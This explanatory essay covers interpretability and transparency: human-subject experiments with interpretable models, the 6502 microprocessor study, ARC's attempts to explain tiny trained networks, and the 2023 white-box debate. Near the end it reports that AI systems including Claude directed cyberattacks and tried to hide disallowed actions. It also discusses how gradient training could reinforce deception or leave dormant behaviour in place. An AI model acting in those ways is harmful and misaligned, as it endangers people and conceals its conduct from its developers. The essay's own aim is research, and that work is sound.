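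The message added no new information, because the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were already on the screen. It helped by directing people's attention to them. The obstacle was therefore attention rather than missing information or difficult reasoning, since most people can see that three bathrooms are too many for a small one-bedroom apartment once they think about it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues stress that they use "overload" to mean a crowded display that draws attention away, not a strain on memory.

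The amount of detail can't explain all the results. Eight weights make a more crowded display than two, yet in the first experiment the people who saw two weights stayed closest to the mistaken price. Anchoring may explain this, but the fourth experiment didn't include the eight-feature model, so it can't show how much worse a more crowded display would be without an anchor.

### Choosing the better of two models

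The number of features may matter less in other tasks. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people which of two models would better predict Airbnb prices. For each model, participants saw a bar chart of the features that contributed most to a prediction. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. The charts showed between one and 19 features, and the number shown had no detectable effect on people's choices.

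This is compatible with the apartment experiments. Someone predicting a weighted sum has to include every feature, so each extra one adds work. Someone choosing between two models can look at a few of the longest bars and ask whether those features ought to matter in New York. That requires knowledge of the housing market, which isn't in the chart. Dinu and colleagues also changed only the number of features the chart displayed, not the model itself.

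The charts also helped participants very little, which makes any effect of length hard to detect. Participants chose correctly 54.8% of the time when the bars were random numbers, and between 50.9% and 61.6% of the time with real explanations, depending on the method. Dinu and colleagues question whether being easy to predict is a good measure of how interpretable a model is for other purposes, but they don't dispute that people find smaller models easier to predict.

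Newer experiments also suggest that seeing a model's workings often helps less than designers hope. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people made predictions with help from a white-box or a black-box model. The difference in accuracy was small and not statistically significant, but letting people adjust the model's predictions did affect their performance.

An explanation may also be too inaccurate to help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this with artificial data that followed a known rule, so the researchers could control exactly how correct each explanation was. Moderately incorrect explanations made people worse at predicting the output, and further errors changed little. But even completely correct explanations did not ensure that people predicted well.

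In *Transferable XAI* (2026), 222 people used explanations in two applications, one about health risks and one about air pollution. They generally did worse in the health application, which involved more complex information. That fits the apartment results, but the two applications also differed in subject, so complexity may not be the only reason.

### Four variables at once

The apartment model has eight features, but they don't interact. A bathroom adds $350,000 whatever the floor area, so someone can work through the features one at a time and keep a running total. This doesn't work when the effect of each variable depends on all the others.

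Suppose fertiliser helps tomatoes only if they get enough water. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction. If the effect depends on water in this way only in full sun, the interaction is three-way, and if it also depends on the soil, the interaction is four-way. Nobody can then say what the fertiliser does without considering the water, sun and soil together.

The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues used graphs of such interactions in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They chose interactions because people can't easily divide them into smaller problems. Participants were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five-way interactions they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most that people can process together.

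This is a limit on what someone can consider at once, not on what they can work out. A patient person with pencil and paper could find a five-way interaction by starting with 32 numbers, if each variable has two values, and calculating differences, then differences between those differences, and so on. They would get the right answer but might end up like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation and still can't see why it gave that result.

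People may not notice that they have reached the limit. In a University of Queensland announcement (2005), Halford warned that a worker with too many variables to consider may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and make the wrong decision. He thought this most likely under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances. The three-bathroom apartment was also an unusual combination, and many people who could see the model's weights gave estimates close to its price.

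### Two lines on a graph

People can also fail when a system has very few parts. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students at MIT and Harvard a graph with two lines, one for the number of people entering a department store each minute for half an hour and one for the number leaving. All the students had taken calculus, and most had degrees in science, engineering or mathematics.

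About 95% of the students could say when the most people entered the store and when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the most people were inside, and only 31% could say when the fewest were.

Neither question needs arithmetic. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, when the lines cross. After that, more people leave than enter. The gap between the lines is clearly larger after minute 13 than before it, so the store ends up emptier than it began and has the fewest people at the end.

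The most common mistake was to think that the store was fullest at minute 8, when it was filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the *correlation heuristic*, the assumption that a total rises and falls with the flow into it. The national debt grows as long as the government runs a deficit, so people who think a smaller deficit reduces the debt are making the same mistake.

When asked when the store was fullest, 17% of students wrongly said that the graph didn't contain enough information to answer, and 25% said the same about when it was emptiest. The graph doesn't give the number of people in the store at the start, but neither question requires it. People who are stuck therefore can't reliably tell whether they need more facts.

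The researchers tested whether the task was too much work by shortening the graph from 30 minutes to 12 and making the numbers smaller. Of the students given this version, 52% found the fullest moment and 41% found the emptiest. These results were not significantly better than before, but the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Showing the numbers in a table or in sentences did not help either.

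Motivation made little difference. In another experiment, 32 undergraduates could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly, instead of staying for up to an hour. Only five found the fullest moment on their first attempt. The researchers told the others which answers were wrong and let them try again, but about one in five still hadn't found the fullest moment when the hour ended.

An even simpler task suggests what the students were missing. A store starts empty, and every minute ten people enter and five leave. The task is to write down how many people are inside after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time. None of the 18 could then tell from a simple graph when the store was fullest, while about half of those who had answered correctly could.

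Cronin and colleagues conclude that many people lack the idea of accumulation, or fail to use it. Two lines on a graph aren't complex, so the difficulty is closer to a missing skill or concept. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* found the same failure among 400 participants. How people look at the graph may also matter, since Fischer and Gonzalez, in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, connect success with attention to the overall pattern instead of its parts.

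### Running a factory with and without a diagram

Psychologists who study *complex problem solving* have long treated hidden information and complexity as separate features of a task. In the early 1980s, Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues had people act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with about 2,000 variables. Joachim Funke and others later wrote that such problems are hard because there are many variables, the variables are connected, they change even when no one makes a decision, and the goals may conflict. The problems are also *intransparent*, meaning people can't see some of the variables or the connections between them.

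Wiebke Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer tested the effect of transparency in 1981 with a simulated shirt factory. Some participants received a diagram of how the factory's variables affected one another, and others had to work this out as they went along. Participants with higher intelligence test scores ran the factory better if they had the diagram, but the researchers found no such connection among those without it.

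This makes sense if the two groups faced different obstacles. People with the diagram had to work out the consequences of facts they already had, which is much like what intelligence tests measure. People without it first had to discover the facts, so reasoning ability alone was less useful. But the result shows which people succeeded, not how much the diagram helped on average.

### Do the same limits apply to experts?

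Experts have the same small working memory as other people, but they can fit more into it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit on immediate memory at about seven items, and later estimates are nearer four. An item can be a whole familiar pattern, which psychologists call a *chunk*. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were in random places, the master did hardly any better than the beginner.

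Despite the limit of four variables, an engineer may understand hundreds of components by seeing them as one power supply. This works only if the system contains recurring patterns that the engineer has learned. Expertise helps much less with systems that aren't compressible, such as a table of coin tosses.

General education is not enough, since most of the MIT students had technical training and still misread the department-store graph. In related experiments, experience with a problem's subject poorly predicted who would solve it. Professional experience doesn't guarantee careful use of explanations either. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found in a 2020 study, cited by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, that data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them.

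However, the apartment experiments also show experts using transparency well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that the model weighted bathrooms heavily, and they used this to invent an apartment that it would overprice. They point out that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Unlike their participants, they were looking for a flaw and had time to find one.

Experiments on laypeople probably underestimate what experts can do with the same model, because experts have training, tools, colleagues and much more time. But the models in these experiments were also tiny. Eight weights were enough to cancel the benefit of transparency for untrained people, and many real systems have millions or billions of parts. Even a very large advantage in skill might not make up for that difference in size.

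## Can experts understand a machine they can inspect completely?

Experts can understand a machine they can inspect completely if it contains the kinds of parts they know to look for. Engineers understand every level of a 1970s microprocessor with 3,510 transistors. But standard methods from neuroscience reveal little about how the same chip works, even when applied to a perfect record of its activity. Researchers have also failed to fully explain a neural network with only 432 weights.

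### A chip studied like a brain

Many neuroscientists believe their main obstacle is a lack of data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested this belief on a machine from which they could collect all the data they wanted.

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. An earlier project, Visual6502, had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the transistors connect. A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on or off. The project's simulator computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

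Jonas and Kording ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip. They treated the games as an animal's behaviour and a transistor switching on as a neuron firing. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they ran ten seconds of each one starting up.

The chip makes a good test because people already know what a satisfying explanation of it looks like. The processor fetches each instruction from memory, a decoder turns it into signals, and the signals switch on the circuits that carry it out. To add two numbers, for example, the signals connect two *registers*, small stores that hold one byte each, to an adder. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of a few transistors each. An engineer can explain how the outputs depend on the inputs at each level, and most computer science students learn these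 explanations.

### What the neuroscience methods found

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring with an algorithm that sorts neurons by their connections. It found several "types" of transistor in one region of the chip. One type stored information between ticks of the chip's clock, and two others mostly turned a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The patterns were real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflected where each transistor sat in the circuit. A list of them doesn't explain what the circuit computes. Jonas and Kording still see a use for wiring maps, since nobody could have built the simulator without one.

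Neuroscientists also infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped every game. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one.

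Transistors do general jobs such as adding, so none of those 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction while it starts up. Breaking the circuit for that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong in this test, but it would also stop any other game that used the instruction. Similarly, some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed harmless to break may be essential for something that none of the three games does in its first few seconds.

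Recording the chip's activity produced results that looked much like results from real brains.

| Analysis | Finding | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Each transistor's activity compared with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | the five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Joint activity of 64 transistors | pairs almost unrelated, but the group strongly coordinated | very simple interactions produce the same statistics as neurons |
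| Average activity in each region | rhythms like those in brain recordings | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Whether one region's past helps predict another's future | some real influences between regions | it missed a real influence and reported a false one |
| Six patterns summarising all the transistors | matches with the clock and with switching between reading and writing memory | the matches don't explain how the chip processes information |

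The brightness result shows how a correlation can arise without a direct connection. A game runs different code and draws different pictures at different stages, so a transistor that is active during a bright stage will appear to respond to brightness. Jonas and Kording think something like this probably happened.

The prediction method, *Granger causality*, correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who didn't already know how the chip works couldn't have told the correct findings from the mistakes.

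The researchers also relied on prior knowledge to interpret the six summary patterns, which they compared with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. A scientist without that list would have found a regular pulse but might not have known that it was a clock.

### Why did the methods fail?

No information was missing from the study as a whole. Someone with the wiring map and unlimited reasoning ability could work out what the chip would do when running any program, even after any change to any transistor. Some analyses discarded information. For example, the regional averages don't record what each transistor was doing. But that information was still in the simulator.

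Complexity alone can't explain the failure either, because engineers with ordinary memories understand the chip. They think about a decoder, some registers and an arithmetic unit rather than 3,510 transistors at once, and look inside a part when they need to. This is the same kind of chunking that lets chess masters remember a position, and it works here because a small team designed the chip in modules.

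The natural comparison is with an engineer who has never seen the 6502 and is given only its wiring map. Jonas and Kording didn't try this, but they write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. An engineer knows that they do and knows how to recognise one. A simple one-bit adder has two inputs and two outputs, the sum and the carry. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1, just as when you add 5 and 5 in decimal, you write 0 and carry 1.

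Someone who had no concept of an adder wouldn't know which groups of transistors to examine. There are about 3 × 10⁵² ways to choose 20 transistors from 3,510. The wiring rules out nearly all of these groups as working circuits, but the groups that do something worth naming aren't labeled.

The existence of an adder follows from the chip's wiring, so it isn't missing information in the strict sense. But a neuroscientist wouldn't know what to look for, and the chip has too many parts for them to find the adder by looking everywhere. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, and say that neuroscientists could understand a processor but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

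Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked and were checking whether standard analyses led towards that answer, so their study doesn't show that experts would fail to work out an unfamiliar chip if they really tried. Better experiments would also have helped. Disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single operation, such as an addition, would have shown which ones that operation needs. Jonas and Kording also recommend methods that search for hierarchy or compare several processors, and they warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains.

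### Two neurons that compare two numbers

Nobody designs the internal parts of a trained neural network, so there may be no adder to look for. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to predict and prevent dangerous behaviour by AI systems, published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks meant as a test for people who want to understand large ones completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and do simple tasks. ARC spent longest on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

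These networks read the list one number at a time. *Hidden neurons* carry information from one step to the next. At each step, every hidden neuron multiplies the new number and the hidden neurons' previous values by its weights and adds up the results. The neuron's new value is this total, or 0 if the total is negative. After the last number, the network combines the hidden values into a score for each position in the list, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

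ARC built one of these networks by hand. It has two hidden neurons, *A* and *B*, which both start at 0. When the network reads a number *x*, they change as follows:

new *A* = *x* + *B* − *A*, or 0 if that is negative

new *B* = *A* − *B* − *x*, or 0 if that is negative.

The score for the first position is *A* − *B*, and the score for the second is *B* − *A*. In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one.

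| List | After the first number | After the second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | *A* = 3, *B* = 0 | *A* = 2, *B* = 0 | 2 and −2 | first position |
| (5, 3) | *A* = 5, *B* = 0 | *A* = 0, *B* = 2 | −2 and 2 | second position |

The network finds the 3 both times. *A* ends up holding the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and *B* holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second. This is true for any two numbers, including negative ones, so the network is always right unless the numbers are equal. Someone who knows this can also predict the effects of changing the network. For example, reversing the signs of the four weights that produce the scores would make it find the larger number instead.

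### Ten weights set by training

ARC worked out the hand-built network by studying a trained one with the same layout. It has ten weights and makes about one mistake in every 13,000 pairs when the numbers are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

The trained weights are less tidy, but the network works in much the same way. When the two numbers are far enough apart, only one hidden neuron is on at the end, and the answer is always right. When they are closer together, both neurons are on. The answer then depends on whether

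*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

is positive or negative. Here *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the two numbers, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are combinations of the weights. A perfect comparison requires *a*₀ and *a*₁ to be equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can only be wrong about numbers that are almost the same, such as 3 and 3.001.

This is enough to calculate the error rate. Each pair of numbers is a point on a graph, and the line *x*₀ = *x*₁ separates the pairs that need different answers. The network's dividing line is slightly tilted, so it gives wrong answers for points in two thin slivers, one at each end of the line, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians and every direction is equally likely, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

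ARC calls this kind of calculation a *mechanistic estimate*, meaning an estimate of how well a network performs that is deduced from the network's structure instead of generalised from examples. The usual alternative is *sampling*, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the mistakes. Detecting mistakes this rare would take tens of thousands of samples, whereas ARC's calculation took a handful of steps.

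A mechanistic estimate can also be very poor. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses between ten positions might estimate that it is right 10% of the time. ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, so ARC needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

### Counting surprises

*Surprise accounting* measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines the total surprise as the surprise in the explanation itself, plus how surprising the result still is to someone who knows the explanation. The surprise in the explanation depends on how many things in it just happened to work out. Both amounts are measured in bits. An event with a one-in-two chance has one bit of surprise, and an event with a one-in-2,048 chance has 11.

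ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, which amounts to 256 bits of surprise.

A simple explanation starts from the circuit's last gate, which is an OR. Noticing this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three times out of four, so 256 "true" results are less surprising, and the total falls to about 107 bits. A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must then be true, so an OR of both is always true. It takes 23 bits to establish this by checking all the gates, but then nothing is left to explain.

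For the trained network with ten weights, ARC counted about 40 bits.

| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Whether *a*₀ or *a*₁ is larger in the four cases with one neuron on | 4 |
| That *a*₀ and *a*₁ are almost equal in the two cases with both neurons on | 22 |
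| Total | 40 |

ARC says that someone fully understands a network if the total surprise, in bits, is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, would be ten bits of optimization. ARC hasn't measured the optimization behind the ten-weight network, but judges that 40 bits is plausible, since it probably took some optimization to make *a*₀ and *a*₁ so nearly equal.

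The tally also depends on how one counts. The four checks in the third row seem to follow from those in the second. For example, if the first number is positive and only *A* is on at the end, *a*₀ divided by *a*₁ is the size of the weight from *A* to itself, which an earlier check already showed to be below 1. Leaving out these four checks would make the total 36. Noticing the OR gate in the circuit counts as one bit because ARC considered two kinds of gate, and with four kinds it would count as two.

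### From 32 weights to 432

The next network ARC studied has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and finds the second-largest of three numbers 98.5% of the time. Even for a network this small, checking every case separately would have made the explanation too long. The researchers shortened it by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several similar cases. They estimated the network's accuracy about as efficiently as sampling would, and say that they "more-or-less" understand it. They also used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

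They could not do the same for a network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights. The network takes ten numbers, one at a time, and finds the second-largest 95.3% of the time. Each of the 16 neurons can be on or off at each of the ten steps, allowing up to 2¹⁶⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁴⁸. That is far too many to check one by one, though most may never occur.

ARC instead looked for neurons whose jobs it could understand, and found five. The neurons are numbered from 0 to 15. The following example uses a list that begins 3, 5, 4 to show what ARC found neurons 2, 4 and 7 do.

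| Neuron | What it holds, approximately | After 3 | After 5 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the largest number before the latest one | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | how far the latest number beats the previous record | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | how far the latest number falls short of the record | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 6 help to work out what the largest number would be if one recent number were missing, which is useful for finding the second-largest. In the list 3, 5, 4, the largest number is still 5 if the 3 or the 4 is missing, but if the 5 is missing, it is 4, the second-largest number in the full list. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

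But the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network must do at least part of the job differently. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of the hand-built design. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. The researchers therefore couldn't use what they knew to calculate why the network is right 95.3% of the time, rather than 80% or 99%.

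No information is missing here. All 432 weights are public and would fit on a sheet of paper. Anyone can run the network to find out how often it is right, or change a weight to see what happens. The obstacle is complexity, and possibly also a lack of the right ideas for describing what the other 11 neurons do.

The 6502 has about eight times as many transistors as this network has weights, yet engineers understand the chip much better. The comparison is rough, because a weight can take many values and a transistor is only a switch. Still, it suggests that the number of parts matters less than whether they form modules whose functions people can name.

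### What readers worked out

Several people took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 of the network with 432 weights. The signals these neurons receive from the others are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the signals, and about 95% in some subsets. But the reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern, and didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

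Another reader, Martin Keane, found that setting all but the two largest numbers to zero made the network right every time. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Disabling almost any neuron made the network much less accurate. As with the chip, this shows that the neurons matter without showing what they do.

Keane also proposed an explanation of how the network stores positions. The values of the hidden neurons follow a spiral as the network processes the list, and the final weights convert the angle reached into a position, much as someone reads the time from the hand of a clock. A smaller correction, about a quarter of the size, keeps the network from choosing the largest number. This correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

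A commenter asked Keane to turn this explanation into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in examples. Keane made some progress by working out which neurons are on after a large number arrives. Once that is fixed, the remaining steps are only multiplication and addition, so they can be combined into one calculation. But each pair of positions for the two largest numbers needs its own calculation, and a list of ten has 90 such pairs. Keane said he was getting close, but didn't post an estimate for the whole network.

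### Is ARC's standard too strict?

ARC demands more than people usually mean by understanding. People don't expect engineers who understand the 6502 to calculate how often it would run a random program correctly, or to show that their explanation of it contains no more surprise than the design process put in. Keane could explain a good deal about the network with 432 weights and predict the effects of some changes to it, which most people would call partial understanding.

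Asking for more is reasonable if the purpose is safety, because ARC wants to find rare dangerous behaviour that might never show up in testing. A formula that fits 99.2% of the variation in four neurons may give no information about that behaviour.

ARC's standard is also easier to meet than proof. A proof about a network must allow for every way its parts could interact, even if most make no difference. ARC discusses work by Jason Gross and colleagues, who proved minimum levels of accuracy for a small network. A proof that checked every input gave the exact accuracy but was very long, and shorter proofs could guarantee only a lower accuracy. ARC instead allows an explanation to assume that parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. This is like estimating that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros because there is no obvious reason to expect more or fewer.

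Even ARC's weaker goal remains unmet for the network with 432 weights. That goal is to find an estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and ARC says achieving it for this network would be a major breakthrough.

In another way, ARC's standard may be too lenient. It would accept a long table of inputs and outputs as a full explanation if no other explanation had less total surprise, though people could learn little from reading it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that a successful explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A computer would use it to make the estimates. ARC describes its aim as "full, algorithmic understanding", in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most other researchers want.

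So an explanation could meet ARC's standard without helping anyone understand the network, and someone could understand a network quite well without meeting the standard. Nobody seems to have fully met the standard for the network with 432 weights, or fully understood it.

### Machines built to resist inspection

Some machines are hard to understand because their designers wanted them to be. Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network as a puzzle, with all its weights. The firm's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* explains that the network output 0 for almost every input, so trying random inputs revealed very little. The designers also made sure the usual search methods wouldn't find an input that gave a different output. Solvers had to study the weights, and at first the company wasn't sure anyone could solve the puzzle.

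Cryptography may allow a much stronger form of disguise. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to achieve *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that their workings are very hard to recover. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no observer limited to polynomial time can tell which one the rewritten code came from. An observer with unlimited computing power could still work out everything the code does, so the obstacle is complexity.

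In a personal account of ARC's work in 2026, one of its researchers says that methods for analysing finished networks would be hopeless if a person or a training process had disguised the weights this way. ARC therefore hopes to watch a network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears.

### Progress since January 2026

ARC has made progress on untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a layered network with random weights without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs, including their average and spread, and calculates how each layer changes that distribution.

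This method beats sampling for networks with many neurons in each layer. ARC tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and in some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. It was even better at estimating the probability of very rare outputs, which sampling usually misses.

The method works because random weights have no special structure. Training creates structure, so the estimates must then account for details that the method ignores. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, keeping the estimates accurate as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

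ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs AI contests, have also set up a competition with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard". In the same account of ARC's work, its researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem about the structure that training creates, and that continued failure even on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

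One disagreement is about how an explanation should divide its limited detail between the many parts of a network. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), by a former ARC researcher, argues that explaining anything interesting would require solving this problem, and that nobody knew how. A later reply says that ARC's newer approach doesn't seem to need a solution. The newer approach replaces a single estimate with a series of estimates that become more accurate with more computing power.

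In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director argues for continuing the work. The director thinks it very likely that trained networks differ from other computations only in complexity and that good explanations of them exist. But the director puts the chance that finding those explanations is practical below 50%, and the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

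ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and the organisation is looking for an engineer to automate more of their work. The challenge suits AI systems in one respect, because anyone can measure how accurate a proposed estimate is. ARC had not announced a solution for the 432-weight network by November 2026, and there seems to be no published solution by an AI system either.

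## Does access to a neural network's weights make it transparent?

Access to a neural network's weights gives people nearly every fact about how it turns an input into an output, but it doesn't make the network easy to understand. Developers can use the weights to change a model's behaviour without knowing how the model works, but explaining the behaviour is much harder. The Alignment Research Center can't yet fully explain a network with 432 weights, and the largest models have more than a billion times as many.

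### The white-box dispute

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the AI lab EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that neural networks are white boxes. Developers have "full read-write access" to a network's internals, she wrote, and can analyse and change them at almost no cost. Nobody can do this with a brain. Parents can't see which of a child's neurons are firing or how strongly they connect, so they have to shape the child's behaviour from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the argument later that year in *AI is easy to control*.

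Belrose's main example was *gradient descent*, the usual way to train a network. The *gradient* contains one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight increased slightly. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, 2 and 0.5. Given an input of 3, it outputs 3, but the right answer is 4, so the squared error is 1. Raising the first weight reduces this error at a rate of 3, and raising the second reduces it at a rate of 12. Adding a hundredth of each rate to its weight makes the weights 2.03 and 0.62. The output is then 3.78, and the squared error falls to 0.05.

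Computing a weight's gradient doesn't require knowing what the weight is for. An algorithm called *backpropagation* finds the gradient for billions of weights with about as much computing as a few ordinary runs of the network. Finding it by nudging one weight at a time and watching the output would take billions of runs.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that having the weights is a long way from understanding what happens inside the network. He thought the weights were a reason for hope, because researchers can study an artificial network more easily than a brain, but he also thought interpretability research was too slow. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point of the argument, which was about how well developers can control a system with gradients, even if they have no idea how it works.

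### A terabyte of machine code

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned Belrose's use of the word "analyse". He asked her to imagine a terabyte of compiled code, which contains the instructions a computer runs but lacks the comments and most of the names that help programmers read the original. Byrnes predicted that most software engineers would call such code closer to a black box, even though they could inspect every bit.

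Belrose replied that the compiled program is still a white box "in a minimal sense", but that making it do something new would take a lot of work. A network with a trillion weights is easier to change because it has a gradient. Machine code has no gradient, so a programmer has to work out which instructions to edit.

Byrnes objected that a system can be easy to adjust but hard to understand. A sealed box with many knobs on the outside would still be a black box. The reverse is also possible. An old thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and trips a switch. Anyone can understand the device after a half-minute explanation, but nobody can change the temperature setting if the dial breaks.

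In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) asked everyone to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box", and offered two statements that he hoped both sides could accept. The first is that developers can see all of a language model's weights and use gradient descent on them. The second is that if the model writes "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it didn't write "banana" might take decades of work. Engineers who work on the Linux kernel, by contrast, can often explain its behaviour in minutes.

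Belrose largely agreed that large language models are hard to understand, so the two sides agreed on more than their wording suggested. She wrote that no complete description of such a model would be intuitive, because the model is too complex to hold in one's head, and that researchers could at best interpret selected parts. She doubted that this mattered much for safety.

| Claim | What it concerns | Did they disagree? |
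|---|---|---|
| Developers can read every weight | access | no |
| Developers can calculate how changing a weight affects the error | access | no |
| Developers can easily explain any output | comprehension | no, neither side believed it |
| Gradient-based training is enough to make powerful AI safe | control | yes |

In a comment on the essay, Kaj Sotala disagreed with Byrnes's estimate of "decades". He expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous way of answering such questions in less than ten years, as long as developers didn't keep switching to completely different kinds of model.

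### What gradients can miss

Belrose argued that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick" because its calculation includes everything that happens inside the network. If a model were secretly planning to kill its users, training would almost certainly make such planning less likely, since it wouldn't help the model score well.

The calculation includes everything, but only for the examples used in training. Suppose a group of neurons stays off during all of them and would switch on only in a rare situation. The error doesn't depend on the weights leading into those neurons, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent on the error leaves them unchanged. Belrose expects training to favour simple solutions without such idle parts. That may be true, but being able to read the weights doesn't guarantee it.

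In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks agreed that white-box access is an advantage, but worried that a model trained to produce answers that look good to human judges may learn to deceive them. Gradient descent would then strengthen the deception, because deceptive answers would get higher scores.

Events since 2023 count against the strongest version of Belrose's claim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed. The developers had all the weights and gradients, yet these behaviours remained after training, and Anthropic's interpretability team had to help investigate the causes. Gradient-based training is still useful, since it is how developers get models to behave well the rest of the time.

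### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for a description of a network that is much shorter than its list of weights and still explains what the network does. In the 1990s, C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others sorted the internal values of small networks into a limited number of states, so they could describe each network as a machine like the ones Moore studied.

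To understand large models, most researchers now look for features and circuits. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that stands for something people can recognise, such as a city or a rhyme. A *circuit* is a group of features or neurons that work together to produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that features describe what information a model contains and circuits describe how the model combines it.

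Features are hard to find by examining single neurons, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts.

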